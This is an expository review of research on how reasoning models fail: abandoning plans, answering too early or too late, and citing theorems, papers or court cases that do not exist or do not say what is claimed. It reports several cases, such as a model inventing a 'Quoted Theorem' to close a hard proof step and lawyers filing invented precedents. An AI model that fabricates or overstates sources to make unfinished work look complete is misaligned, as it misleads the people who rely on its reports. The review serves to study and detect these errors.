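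Abandonment takes up many tokens but is only weakly related to wrong answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval of the odds ratio is 0.95 to 1.20 for branches, which is consistent with no effect, and 1.03 to 1.46 for subgoals. When Li and colleagues compared only puzzles that the model solved in some attempts and failed in others, neither ratio differed clearly from 1. The model often returns to an abandoned branch or reaches the answer by another route. It returned to 71 per cent of abandoned branches in the 24 Game, 43 per cent in ZebraLogic and 22 per cent in PlanBench.

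The token counts overstate the waste, because the tokens a model generates after abandoning a plan may include the successful solution. If a model drops a good idea halfway through its trace and solves the puzzle another way, the whole second half counts as waste.

The odds ratios, on the other hand, may understate the harm. Abandoning a good plan can make a trace longer, and longer traces fail more often, but the odds ratios compare traces of equal length, so they leave out any harm that comes from the extra length. They also exclude traces that ran out of tokens, which made up 27 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts at ZebraLogic.

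Unfinished traces seem to fail more because the model continues from a dead end than because it abandons a plan. In ZebraLogic, 58 per cent of the tokens in unfinished traces were in steps from which no correct solution could be reached, compared with 25 per cent in finished traces. Traces in which the model abandoned a branch were also less likely to run out of tokens than other traces of the same length.

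A faulty derivation does more damage to the answer than a dropped plan does. In the 24 Game, the model was given 4, 6, 8 and 10 and computed 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, which uses the 8 twice and leaves out the 4. Of the wrong answers in the game, 65 per cent depended on such an infeasible derivation, compared with only 1 per cent of correct answers. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these errors.

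False rejection belongs to both kinds of failure, because the model abandons a workable branch after a mistake leads it to rule the branch out. Having ruled it out, the model seldom returns. It went back to only 1.5 per cent of such branches in PlanBench and about a fifth in the other two tasks.

### Answering too early and too late

The odds ratio of about ten for premature finalization follows mostly from how the failure is defined. ARBOR records it when the model commits to an answer that is incorrect or incomplete, so a trace that contains one is likely to end in a wrong answer. For premature answers that the model later revised, Li and colleagues found a ratio of 2.11. This fell to 1.41, with a confidence interval that includes 1, when they compared attempts at the same puzzle. ARBOR also misses lucky guesses, because an unsupported answer does not count as premature if it happens to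 be right.

In the 24 Game, 66 per cent of the 915 premature answers rested on an infeasible derivation. In 67 per cent of the cases, the model had checked its answer and accepted it. When the model revised a premature answer, a failed check came before the revision only 7 per cent of the time. Telling a model to verify its answer before committing may therefore help less than one would hope.

Models can also fail by continuing after they have found an answer. Asked to make 24 from 4, 6, 10 and 11, Qwen3-8B found (4 × 6) × (11 − 10) = 24, said that the expression was valid, and went on to try other combinations. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues) classifies stopping too early and stopping too late as one kind of error, a misjudged stopping point, separate from choosing the wrong subtask or solving one incorrectly.

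Many of the failed traces in ARBOR lost a correct solution this way. Of the traces that gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens, 31 per cent in the 24 Game had contained a complete, correct solution at some point, as had 17 per cent in ZebraLogic and 15 per cent in PlanBench. In the 24 Game, 54 per cent of the traces that lost a solution ended with a wrong answer and 34 per cent ran out of tokens. The odds ratio of 0.08 for post-answer attempts obscures this harm, because only a model that has already found a correct solution can make such an attempt, and most models in that position go on to answer correctly.

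### Do people agree with ARBOR's labels?

Four language-technology researchers judged samples of the flagged steps, with one researcher per step. They confirmed 78 per cent of ARBOR's unsupported deductions but only 32 per cent of the abandoned branches and subgoals. Li and colleagues point out that the text of a trace rarely shows whether a branch was still workable. That would explain undecided cases, but not the 30 of 45 abandonment flags that the annotators rejected outright.

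The findings on how much abandonment harms correctness therefore depend on ARBOR's least reliable labels. If many of the flagged steps are not real abandonments, they dilute the comparison and pull the odds ratio toward 1. The true odds ratio could be larger than 1.07 or 1.24.

Li and colleagues also tested simpler ways to find failures, which examine the text of a step without tracking the state of the puzzle. To detect abandonment, they searched for switch words such as "alternatively". To detect faulty deductions, they used a process reward model, which scores each step for correctness, and token confidence, which flags steps where the language model gave low probabilities to the words it wrote.

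| Failure | Method | Flags the annotators confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned branch or subgoal | ARBOR | 32% |
| Abandoned branch or subgoal | Switch words | 27% |
| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% |
| Unsupported deduction | Process reward model | 9% |
| Unsupported deduction | Token confidence | 11% |

With about 45 flags per method, the difference between ARBOR and switch words is too small to mean much, but ARBOR has a large advantage on unsupported deductions. In one ZebraLogic trace, the process reward model passed a step that contradicted the assumption of the current case and flagged the step where the model correctly withdrew that case. Judging either step requires knowing an assumption made more than 20 steps earlier. ARBOR also found 80 per cent of the confirmed errors, against 9 and 11 per cent for the other two methods, but this comparison is biased towards ARBOR because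 35 of the 44 confirmed errors came from its own flags.

ARBOR requires puzzles with a finite set of possibilities and answers that a program can check, so it cannot yet determine whether a line of argument in a mathematical proof or a legal opinion was still viable. Li and colleagues also tuned the labeling model to the Qwen3 family's style. Its accuracy was at least 89 per cent, but they measured this on the same traces they used for tuning. Other models may abandon plans more or less often, and for different reasons.

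### Making a model stay with its plan

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce underthinking by making words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", less likely. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Their method, the thought switching penalty, subtracts a constant α from the logits of these words during the first β tokens of each thought. They chose α = 3 and β = 600 after trying a range of values on older AIME problems. Subtracting 3 from a word's logit divides its odds by e³, or about 20, so the model can still pick the word if its original logit is high enough.

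| Model | Test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Hardest problems in MATH500 | 83.1% | 83.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Accuracy rose in every row, but most gains were small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so QwQ's gain of 5.8 points is fewer than two extra problems per attempt at the test, and DeepSeek-R1's gain is about a third of a problem. The penalty cut DeepSeek-R1's switch words from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, so most of the switches it prevented made no difference to the answer. Wang and colleagues also tried telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. It used slightly fewer switch words, but its accuracy fell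 to 72.4 per cent.

*SmartSwitch* (2025) later tested the penalty on AIME 2024 and reports that it raised accuracy only from 28.9 to 31.3 per cent, while the paper's own method reached 40.0 per cent. The paper attributes the small gain to the fact that the penalty discourages all switches equally, including those away from ideas that no longer look promising. ARBOR's data support this explanation. Half of the steps with a switch word left a branch that was already dead, so a uniform penalty discourages justified switches about as often as unjustified ones.

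Li and colleagues suggest applying the penalty only while the model has not decided whether its current idea works. In the 24 Game, the model tended to abandon a branch when it had neither checked the latest idea nor tried anything that built on it. A classifier with access to the state of the tree used such signs to distinguish abandonments from similar steps where the model continued with the branch. Given one step of each kind, it ranked the abandonment higher 91 per cent of the time. Nobody has tested whether a penalty based on these signs improves answers, and a working system would have to detect them while the model is still writing.

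### Eleven attempts at a research problem

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a Tier 4 problem that asks for the exact value of a large integer. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, no model had solved it until Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4 and one of those runs succeeded. NDTV reports eleven attempts in all. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven runs by an unnamed model, one of them correct. These are almost certainly the same runs.

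The official solution has seven steps. The first is to identify a simpler structure inside the problem, and the last is to use a symmetry that cancels most of the final calculation. Each of the eleven runs started from scratch and used more than about 100,000 tokens of reasoning. All of them at least partly found the first two steps, but only the successful run fully found the last.

Six runs submitted a program to compute the answer, and one program was correct. Two runs answered zero because they saw that one part of the answer vanishes and concluded that there was nothing to count. The other three worked out small cases and interpolated from them to the number the problem asked for. Their guesses were 6.4, 6.5 and 6.8 per cent too high. The similar errors suggest that all three made the same mistaken approximation, but someone who saw only their answers might have taken the close agreement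 as evidence that they were right.

The interpolated guesses are clear cases of premature finalization, since small cases could not establish an exact large integer. They are less clearly cases of abandoning a workable plan. By Naskręcki's account, none of the three runs had found any part of the last four steps, so they may never have had a complete plan. Naskręcki calls the general difficulty a "last-mile problem", in which the model finds substantial parts of the solution but cannot assemble them. For most of the runs, however, several of the missing parts were mathematical ideas that persistence alone would not have produced.

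Naskręcki scored each run from 0 to 7, with one point for each step fully found and half a point for each step partly found. Several of the published group averages do not match these scores:

| Runs | Number | Published average | Average of the listed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a program | 6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Interpolated a guess | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Answered zero | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All without a program | 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
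| All runs | 11 | 2.68 | 2.64 |

The published 3.4 is the average of the five failed programs without the successful one, and the 0.6 leaves out a run that answered zero but scored 2.5. With both runs included, the runs with a program scored 4 times as high as the others, rather than the 5.7 times Naskręcki reports. The listed scores are also uncertain, because the step-by-step grid in the same document adds up to a higher total for every run except the successful one. Naskręcki wrote the analysis with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, which may have introduced some of these errors. The gap between the groups also does not show that writing a program helped, since runs with a better understanding of the problem had more to put into a program.

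In the successful run, the model called its answer "our best guess". It could not run its program on the full-sized problem during the session, so it had no direct way to confirm the result. The model expressed similar doubts in unsuccessful runs, so its stated confidence was useless for picking out the right answer.

All this evidence comes from one problem and one model from early 2026. Later models do far better on the benchmark as a whole. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on a revised version of Tier 4.

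### Stopping partway through a manual

Professional manuals provide a different test because they prescribe the steps, so a model does not have to discover a plan. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 two such tasks. The first was to read a hospital discharge summary and list every diagnosis code required by the American ICD-10-CM rules, whose index and code list alone fill more than 3,000 pages. The second was to calculate the offense level, a number used in setting federal prison sentences, from the facts of a case. The best of four setups produced exactly the right set of codes in 1 per cent of 1,000 medical cases and the right offense level in 15.5 per cent of 200 sentencing cases.

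Soni and colleagues then examined 50 failed runs, half from each task, and classified each by the first visible point where it went wrong. GPT-5 had tools for searching and reading the manuals in these runs. Seven runs stopped before the procedure was complete. In three medical cases the model did not finish looking for secondary diagnoses, and in four sentencing cases it did not finish calculating the offense level. The manuals still specified what to do next, so these are some of the clearest examples of plan abandonment outside mathematics and puzzles.

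In a much larger group, 38 of the 50 runs, the model followed the wrong path through the manual or combined partial results inconsistently. In the medical cases, it typically chose the wrong family of codes early and then worked consistently within it. In the remaining five runs, all in sentencing, it missed a required adjustment or another late step.

Stopping early may be more common than 7 runs in 50, because the classification records only the first error. In the medical task, 59 per cent of the codes that GPT-5 listed with these tools were correct, but it found only 27 per cent of the codes it should have. It therefore listed fewer than half as many codes as the human coders (27/59), or about 6 per case compared with an average of nearly 13. Some codes may be missing because the model was cautious about uncertain diagnoses, but a model that chose the wrong family of codes for one diagnosis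 could also have stopped before it reached the others.

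## Citing sources that do not exist or do not say what is claimed

In the medical and sentencing tasks, GPT-5 could look up the rules in the manuals. A model that works without documents has to rely on what it remembers from training. There is nothing wrong with this in principle, since mathematicians also support steps with known theorems instead of proving everything from scratch. An appeal to recalled authority is legitimate if it meets four conditions:

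- The source exists.
- The source states the claim.
- The conditions of the cited result hold in the problem at hand.
- The cited result does not depend on the claim that the solver is trying to prove.

The domino trace that answered 2131 did not meet all of them, because that value belongs to a wider board.

A model may invent a source. It may also credit a real paper with a statement that the paper does not contain, or overstate a real theorem, for instance by leaving out a condition. A reader can quickly detect an invented paper by searching the literature, but has to open the paper to find an invented statement and compare the theorem with its original wording to notice an overstatement.

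### The First Proof tests

Some of the best evidence on such citations comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems whose solutions they have found but not yet published. A model can therefore use related work, but it cannot copy the solution from the internet or remember it from training.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published the first batch of ten questions in February and kept their own proofs, each about five pages or less, encrypted for about a week. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system. The organisers did not control how much human help the systems received or formally grade the answers. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, though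 experts disagreed about one of the six. In the organisers' own tests, the best public models had solved only two of the questions.

Those tests used ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and the prompts asked for the standards of scholarship usual in the mathematical literature. Question 5, from the topologist Andrew Blumberg and two collaborators, asks for a definition and a theorem about spectra (objects in algebraic topology) that carry the symmetries of a finite group. In the best answers, the definition and the statement of the theorem were essentially correct. Their proofs, like the human proof, followed the outline of an earlier paper by Hill and Yarnall, but some of their details were sketchy or garbled.

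Other runs on the same question cited nonexistent lemmas from Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel. One run invented a paper and attributed the result to it. Blumberg's commentary does not give the number of runs, so an error rate cannot be calculated from it. These runs do show that a model can invent a source for an essentially correct theorem, and a reader who checks only the theorem will not notice. On Question 1, ChatGPT cited a real note as a detailed proof, although the note contains only a short sketch.

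Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the second batch, a formal test, in *First Proof Second Batch*. Nature called the test the first to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians. The human proofs could be up to eight pages long. Before choosing the ten problems, the organisers tried the candidates on several public models and dropped two that followed quickly from published results.

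The organisers ran every system themselves between May 28 and June 1. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and combine their work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, ProofCouncil could also consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck.

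Thirty mathematicians then spent two days at Harvard judging the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The organisers combined these ratings into one verdict, and the top two grades counted as a pass. A mathematical gap was minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without a further review. The organisers also told the referees to give a correct, comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations, so a solution could pass with incorrect references.

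Errors at OpenAI's end prevented ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6, so the systems produced 39 solutions. The organisers passed 17 of them, judging five essentially flawless. Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system.

| System | Solutions that passed | Solutions with a wrong, irrelevant or invented citation | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | 2 | $3,186 |
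| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | 2 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 7 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | 2 | $1,014 |

The citation counts are minimums because they include only the faults that the referees reported. Of the 13 solutions with such a fault, ten failed, compared with 12 of the other 26. In eight of the ten failures, the bad citation supported a step the proof needed. The citations did not necessarily cause the failures, because a model that cannot prove a hard step may be more likely to cite something false instead, and the solution would have failed anyway.

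### Where the false citations appeared

The referees repeatedly complained that the solutions worked out routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest ones. Sometimes a solution supported the hard step by citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, similarly told Moskowitz (*First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*) that the answers had abundant citations for routine steps but less detail on the most difficult parts. A long list of references is therefore weak evidence that a proof is sound.

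Problem 4, by the mathematician Larry Guth, concerns maps from one four-dimensional box R onto another box S. The map may not enlarge any two-dimensional area. Write R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄ for the side lengths of R, and S₁ to S₄ for those of S. The task is to prove that there is a positive constant k such that whenever R₁ ≤ kS₁, at least one of these inequalities holds:

R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄ or R₁R₂R₃R₄ > kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄.

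In other words, if R is much thinner than S in its shortest direction, it has to compensate in its other dimensions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated an essentially equivalent "Quoted Theorem" and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. That paper exists but contains no such result. The model then derived the answer from the supposed theorem in a few easy steps. All three referees noticed that the argument was circular. No system made substantial progress on this problem, although ProofCouncil's solution contained some useful ideas and clearly stated that it had not proved the main result.

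Problem 3 shows how a valid argument can rest on false references. Suppose that several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability p. For which values of p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are? This fails for p = 0.6, for example. With two coins of weight one half, both have to land heads for the total to reach 0.6, and the chance of that is 0.36.

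The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both relied on a similar pair of lemmas. One compared weighted coins with equally weighted ones, and the other estimated how often equally weighted coins exceed their average. Both solutions presented the lemmas as results from the literature, but the referees could not find them in the cited sources. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA solution's comparison lemma and noted that even a slightly weaker version of ChatGPT's would amount to a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open.

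In ChatGPT's solution, the steps from the lemmas to the conclusion for every p up to 1/3 appeared correct. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had proved the statement only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, so a short proof for the whole range should have aroused suspicion. The UCLA harness also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the agreement between the two systems was not independent evidence. ProofCouncil, built on the same model, passed because it claimed less. It proved the statement for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, and gave counterexamples for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1.

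A citation that overstates a real theorem is harder to spot. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain random process has at most one invariant distribution, meaning one that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT cited a real type of result but said that a property holds everywhere, when the result guarantees it only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty, and ChatGPT called the stronger property the "key point". All three referees rejected the solution, and the organisers remarked that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. Scientific American had reported the same fault in the first batch.

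A model can also quote a theorem correctly and apply it where its conditions do not hold. Problem 2 is a variant of a question about the shortest strip of paper that can form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. Richard Schwartz had recently solved the original question for paper, which bends but does not stretch. The maps in the new problem shorten some edges and lengthen others. Momus applied Schwartz's theorem to them by assuming that it covered all such bands, but this was essentially what the problem asked the systems to prove.

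On the same problem, ChatGPT credited a smooth version of the paper band to Michael Sadowsky, whose construction is less smooth than claimed. Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver gave the first smooth construction in 1977. The result was true and published, so correcting the reference was enough, and the solution passed with minor revisions. A false citation does little harm when a correct source exists, but when no proof is known, it hides that the work is unfinished.

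### Why remembered references can be plausible but false

Research on simpler facts suggests that some of these errors may occur because a model has stored a fact but cannot reliably retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage. Two questions followed the order of the original text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

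They collected eight responses to every question. Let g(q) be the share of correct responses to question q, leaving out the few responses that the grader could not clearly mark as right or wrong. Their definitions were:

- A model has stored a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks that include the passage.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without the passage.

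Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. With a chain of thought, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model counts as having stored a fact after one success but must succeed four times to count as knowing it. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the four questions, independently of the others, it would know only 66 per cent of the facts. The comparison between common and rare facts is more informative because it applies the same standard to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Among stored facts, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the common ones but 63.3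 per cent of the rare ones.

Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones for most models, which could often recognise an answer they had failed to produce.

A reference to a lemma combines both difficulties. Few documents mention a particular lemma in a specialised paper, so its number is a rare fact. A paper also usually gives the number before the statement, while a solver starts with the statement and needs the number. But the general form of a reference is common, so after the words "by Lemma", a model can produce a plausible number whether or not it can recall the right one, and readers can't tell from the text alone which happened. This explanation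 is an inference, because Calderon and colleagues did not test theorems or citations. Models may also have stored much less of the research literature than of Wikipedia.

A chain of thought helped the reasoning models recover 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that they had not stored. Longer reasoning may therefore help a model find a real theorem that it has learned but cannot recall directly, but it is much less useful for a paper that the model has never learned.

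Poor recall is also an unlikely explanation for the theorem that ChatGPT attributed to Guth. A model that misremembered the paper would probably produce a related theorem, but this one matched the problem almost exactly. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement and told the model not to return until the proof was complete. When no proof is available, a citation is the easier way to meet those demands. One could test this explanation by giving the model the same problems with a prompt that explicitly allows a partial answer.

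### How citation checkers work

A proof checker such as Lean rejects the name of a lemma that does not exist, but in a prose proof someone has to look up each reference. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) automated this work with an open-source system in which some AI agents write proofs and others check them. They built the checks because a high percentage (they give no exact figure) of the citations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in research-level proofs contained errors without them. The errors included made-up theorems, results credited to the wrong source, web addresses that do not exist and real sources that did not contain the claimed statement.

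QED requires the writing agent to quote every cited theorem exactly, give its source and location, and show that its conditions hold. A separate agent, which sees the proof but not the writer's working, then makes five checks. It opens the web address and compares the title and authors, which exposes invented sources. It looks for the statement at the given location and compares the wording, which exposes invented and overstated results. It also checks that the proof applies the result correctly and meets all its conditions. QED starts line-by-line verification only after a proof has passed these and several other checks.

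The early checks mostly involve looking things up. Reading Proposition 9.1 in Guth's paper would have exposed the false theorem in Problem 4. In Problem 10, Momus supported a wrong definition by citing a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in the required generality. The last check needs mathematical judgment, because the agent has to understand both the theorem and the new problem.

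An and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. Without the required citation format, the writing agent did not state the cited results precisely, and in some attempts it misstated a theorem so that the step no longer followed. Without the separate checks, a key step in one attempt relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. These trials covered only two probability problems, so they illustrate the errors but do not measure how often the checks prevent them.

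When the full verifier ran on GPT-5.5, it accepted 17 of 214 proposed proofs, and human experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. This is a good record, but the sample is small. A verifier that was wrong about 16 per cent of the proofs it accepted would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistake in 17 independent cases. These cases are not fully independent, because the experts confirmed solutions to only five research projects. The result also reflects all of QED's checks together, so it does not show how much the citation checks contributed.

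The harnesses in First Proof's second batch also tried to check citations, but the referees still found many faults. One likely reason is that a checker works through the references a proof gives and can easily overlook a missing one. On Problem 2, ProofCouncil followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line and used the same labels, T, B, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness also reproduced Schwartz's arguments and cited two older works on the subject but not Schwartz. The referees reported missing references in at least 15 of the 39 solutions. These omissions did not make the proofs wrong, but in a journal submission they could have counted as plagiarism.

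A citation can also be nearly right, which makes the error difficult to catch. On Problem 8, ProofCouncil cited two sources for a general fact about matroids, structures that generalise independence in geometry and algebra. One source proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the general fact was probably true but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. A checker that tests only whether a claim is plausible and the source is on the right topic would probably accept such a citation.

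The checker may also share the writer's weaknesses. In early versions of QED, An and colleagues used one model both to write and to check proofs, in separate calls, and the checker often missed subtle flaws. The UCLA harness used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model throughout, which might explain why it kept the two unsupported lemmas in Problem 3.

Even so, imperfect checking may be better than none. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness each had two solutions with a wrong, irrelevant or invented citation, compared with seven for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The harnesses also did far more work on each problem, so citation checking may not explain the whole difference.

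### Invented precedents in court

Lawyers and people who represent themselves have had the same problem with legal precedents. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions made up by ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin), a public database of such incidents, lists ten invented cases in that filing. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts that Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned the lawyers in June 2023 and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

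At the end of 2025 the database listed 712 decisions, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026 it contained about three times as many, with 2,184 cases worldwide and 1,492 of them in the United States, according to a copy that the software vendor Vaquill examined. The errors may not have grown as fast, because courts may have become better at noticing invented material. The database also cannot give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem or contained false citations that no one caught. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, according to Hicks.

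Charlotin records "fabricated" and "misrepresented" material separately, much as the First Proof referees had to distinguish invented theorems from misquoted ones. Searching court records will show that a decision does not exist, and the nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for this. Misrepresentation takes more work to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.

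Courts have started to require both kinds of check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court rule under which filers must verify that the authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited". These checks are still needed when the model has access to real documents. The library also cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

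## Calling an unproved claim a standard result

Even a false citation gives the reader something to look up. A model can also support a step by calling it "well known" or "a standard argument" and naming no source at all. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this "premise smuggling". A plainer name for the result is an unsupported premise, a claim that meets four conditions:

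- It is nontrivial, so a reader who knows the field would want a reason for it.
- It is load-bearing, so the conclusion no longer follows without it.
- The solution does not prove it.
- The solution names no source for it.

The remark "it grows about fourfold" in the domino example meets all four conditions. The definition applies whether or not the claim is true, because a reader who has only the solution usually can't tell.

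### A random field and its shifted copy

A clear example comes from Martin Hairer's Question 1 in First Proof's first batch. It concerns a random field, which assigns a random value to every point of a space, such as a temperature to every point of a room. Here the space is a three-dimensional box whose opposite faces are joined, and the values fluctuate so much that only their weighted averages over regions are well defined. The Φ⁴₃ measure, from quantum field theory, gives the probabilities for such a field when it interacts with itself.

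Suppose we draw a field from this measure and add a fixed smooth function ψ to it. The shifted field has its own probability measure. The question is whether the two measures are equivalent, meaning that they give probability zero to the same sets of fields.

A simpler example shows how a shift can destroy equivalence. Adding 1 to a single random number from a bell curve centred on 0 gives a new measure equivalent to the old one, because any value possible under one is possible under the other. But if 1 is added to every number in an infinite list of independent draws from the same curve, the average of the first n numbers tends to 1 instead of 0, so one can tell with certainty from the whole list which measure it came from. Mathematicians call two such measures mutually singular. A random field contains infinitely many numbers, so a shift could either preserve equivalence or destroy it.

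Write μ for the Φ⁴₃ measure and ν for the Gaussian free field, a simpler measure without the interaction. The tempting argument runs as follows:

1. μ is equivalent to ν.
2. ν is equivalent to shifted ν. This follows from the Cameron–Martin theorem, which gives the exact condition for a shift to preserve equivalence in the Gaussian case. Every smooth ψ meets it.
3. By step 1, shifted μ is equivalent to shifted ν. Therefore shifted μ is equivalent to shifted ν, to ν and finally to μ.

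Everything after step 1 is correct. Step 1 is also correct in two dimensions, but in three dimensions μ and ν are mutually singular. μ and shifted μ are mutually singular there too, so the answer to the question is no.

The proof by Hairer and Jacopo Peroni, which Abouzaid and colleagues published with the other solutions, uses a quantity that plays the role of the average in the list example. They remove all waves above frequency N from a field u, which leaves a smooth field u_N, and compute

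u_N³ − 3c_N u_N + 9d_N u_N.

The numbers c_N and d_N correct for the field's roughness, and d_N grows at least as fast as log N. The expression is multiplied by ψ, integrated over the box and divided by (log N)^γ, where γ can be 3/4, for example. As N grows, the result tends to 0 for a field drawn from μ. If the field has been shifted, the last term adds 9d_N∫ψ², which grows faster than (log N)^γ, so the result grows without limit.

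Rejecting step 1 would have invalidated the proof without answering the question. Hairer explains that, in a sense that allows fractional dimensions, μ stops being equivalent to the free field ν at dimension 8/3, whereas the borderline for shifts is exactly 3. Between these dimensions, μ would be singular to ν but still equivalent to its own shifted copy.

Hairer's commentary on the tests of ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confirms the main point. In some runs, the model assumed the false equivalence and correctly deduced the false conclusion from it. Hairer does not give the number of runs. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee present the sentence "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory" as part of First Proof's evidence, but Hairer does not quote it. It comes from one of their own runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model.

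### Hard cases for the definition

In the same run, Flash called it "well known" that smooth functions on the box belong to H¹, the space of functions whose square and squared slope both have finite integrals. Step 2 depends on this fact, and Flash neither proved it nor named a source. The phrase "well known" is harmless here because the claim is trivial. A smooth function on this box has bounded values and slopes, so both integrals are finite.

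What counts as trivial depends on the reader. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a checker that goes through a proof step by step. For every outside fact that a step uses, the checking model must write down the exact statement, a proof or precise source, and the reason it applies. Sun tried the checker on 21 solutions to First Proof questions, of which 11 were valid. The checker failed to approve three of the valid ones because they relied on unstated conventions. In Question 7, for example, specialists take it for granted that the groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. Without that background, the checking model treated the assumption as a gap, as a student might well have done.

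A true claim can meet all four conditions. The claim that μ and ν are mutually singular did so before 2020. In *The Φ⁴₃ measure via Girsanov's theorem* (2020), Barashkov and Gubinelli describe it as folklore. They could find no written proof, apart from a related result on fields at a single time, so they wrote one. *Singularity of Solutions to Singular SPDEs* (Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji, 2024) traces the knowledge to a construction that Glimm published in 1968. A mathematician who used the fact in 2010 without giving a reason would have relied on an unsupported premise that happened to be correct. It makes sense to count such cases, because an outsider could not have distinguished this piece of folklore from the opposite claim that Flash later called fundamental.

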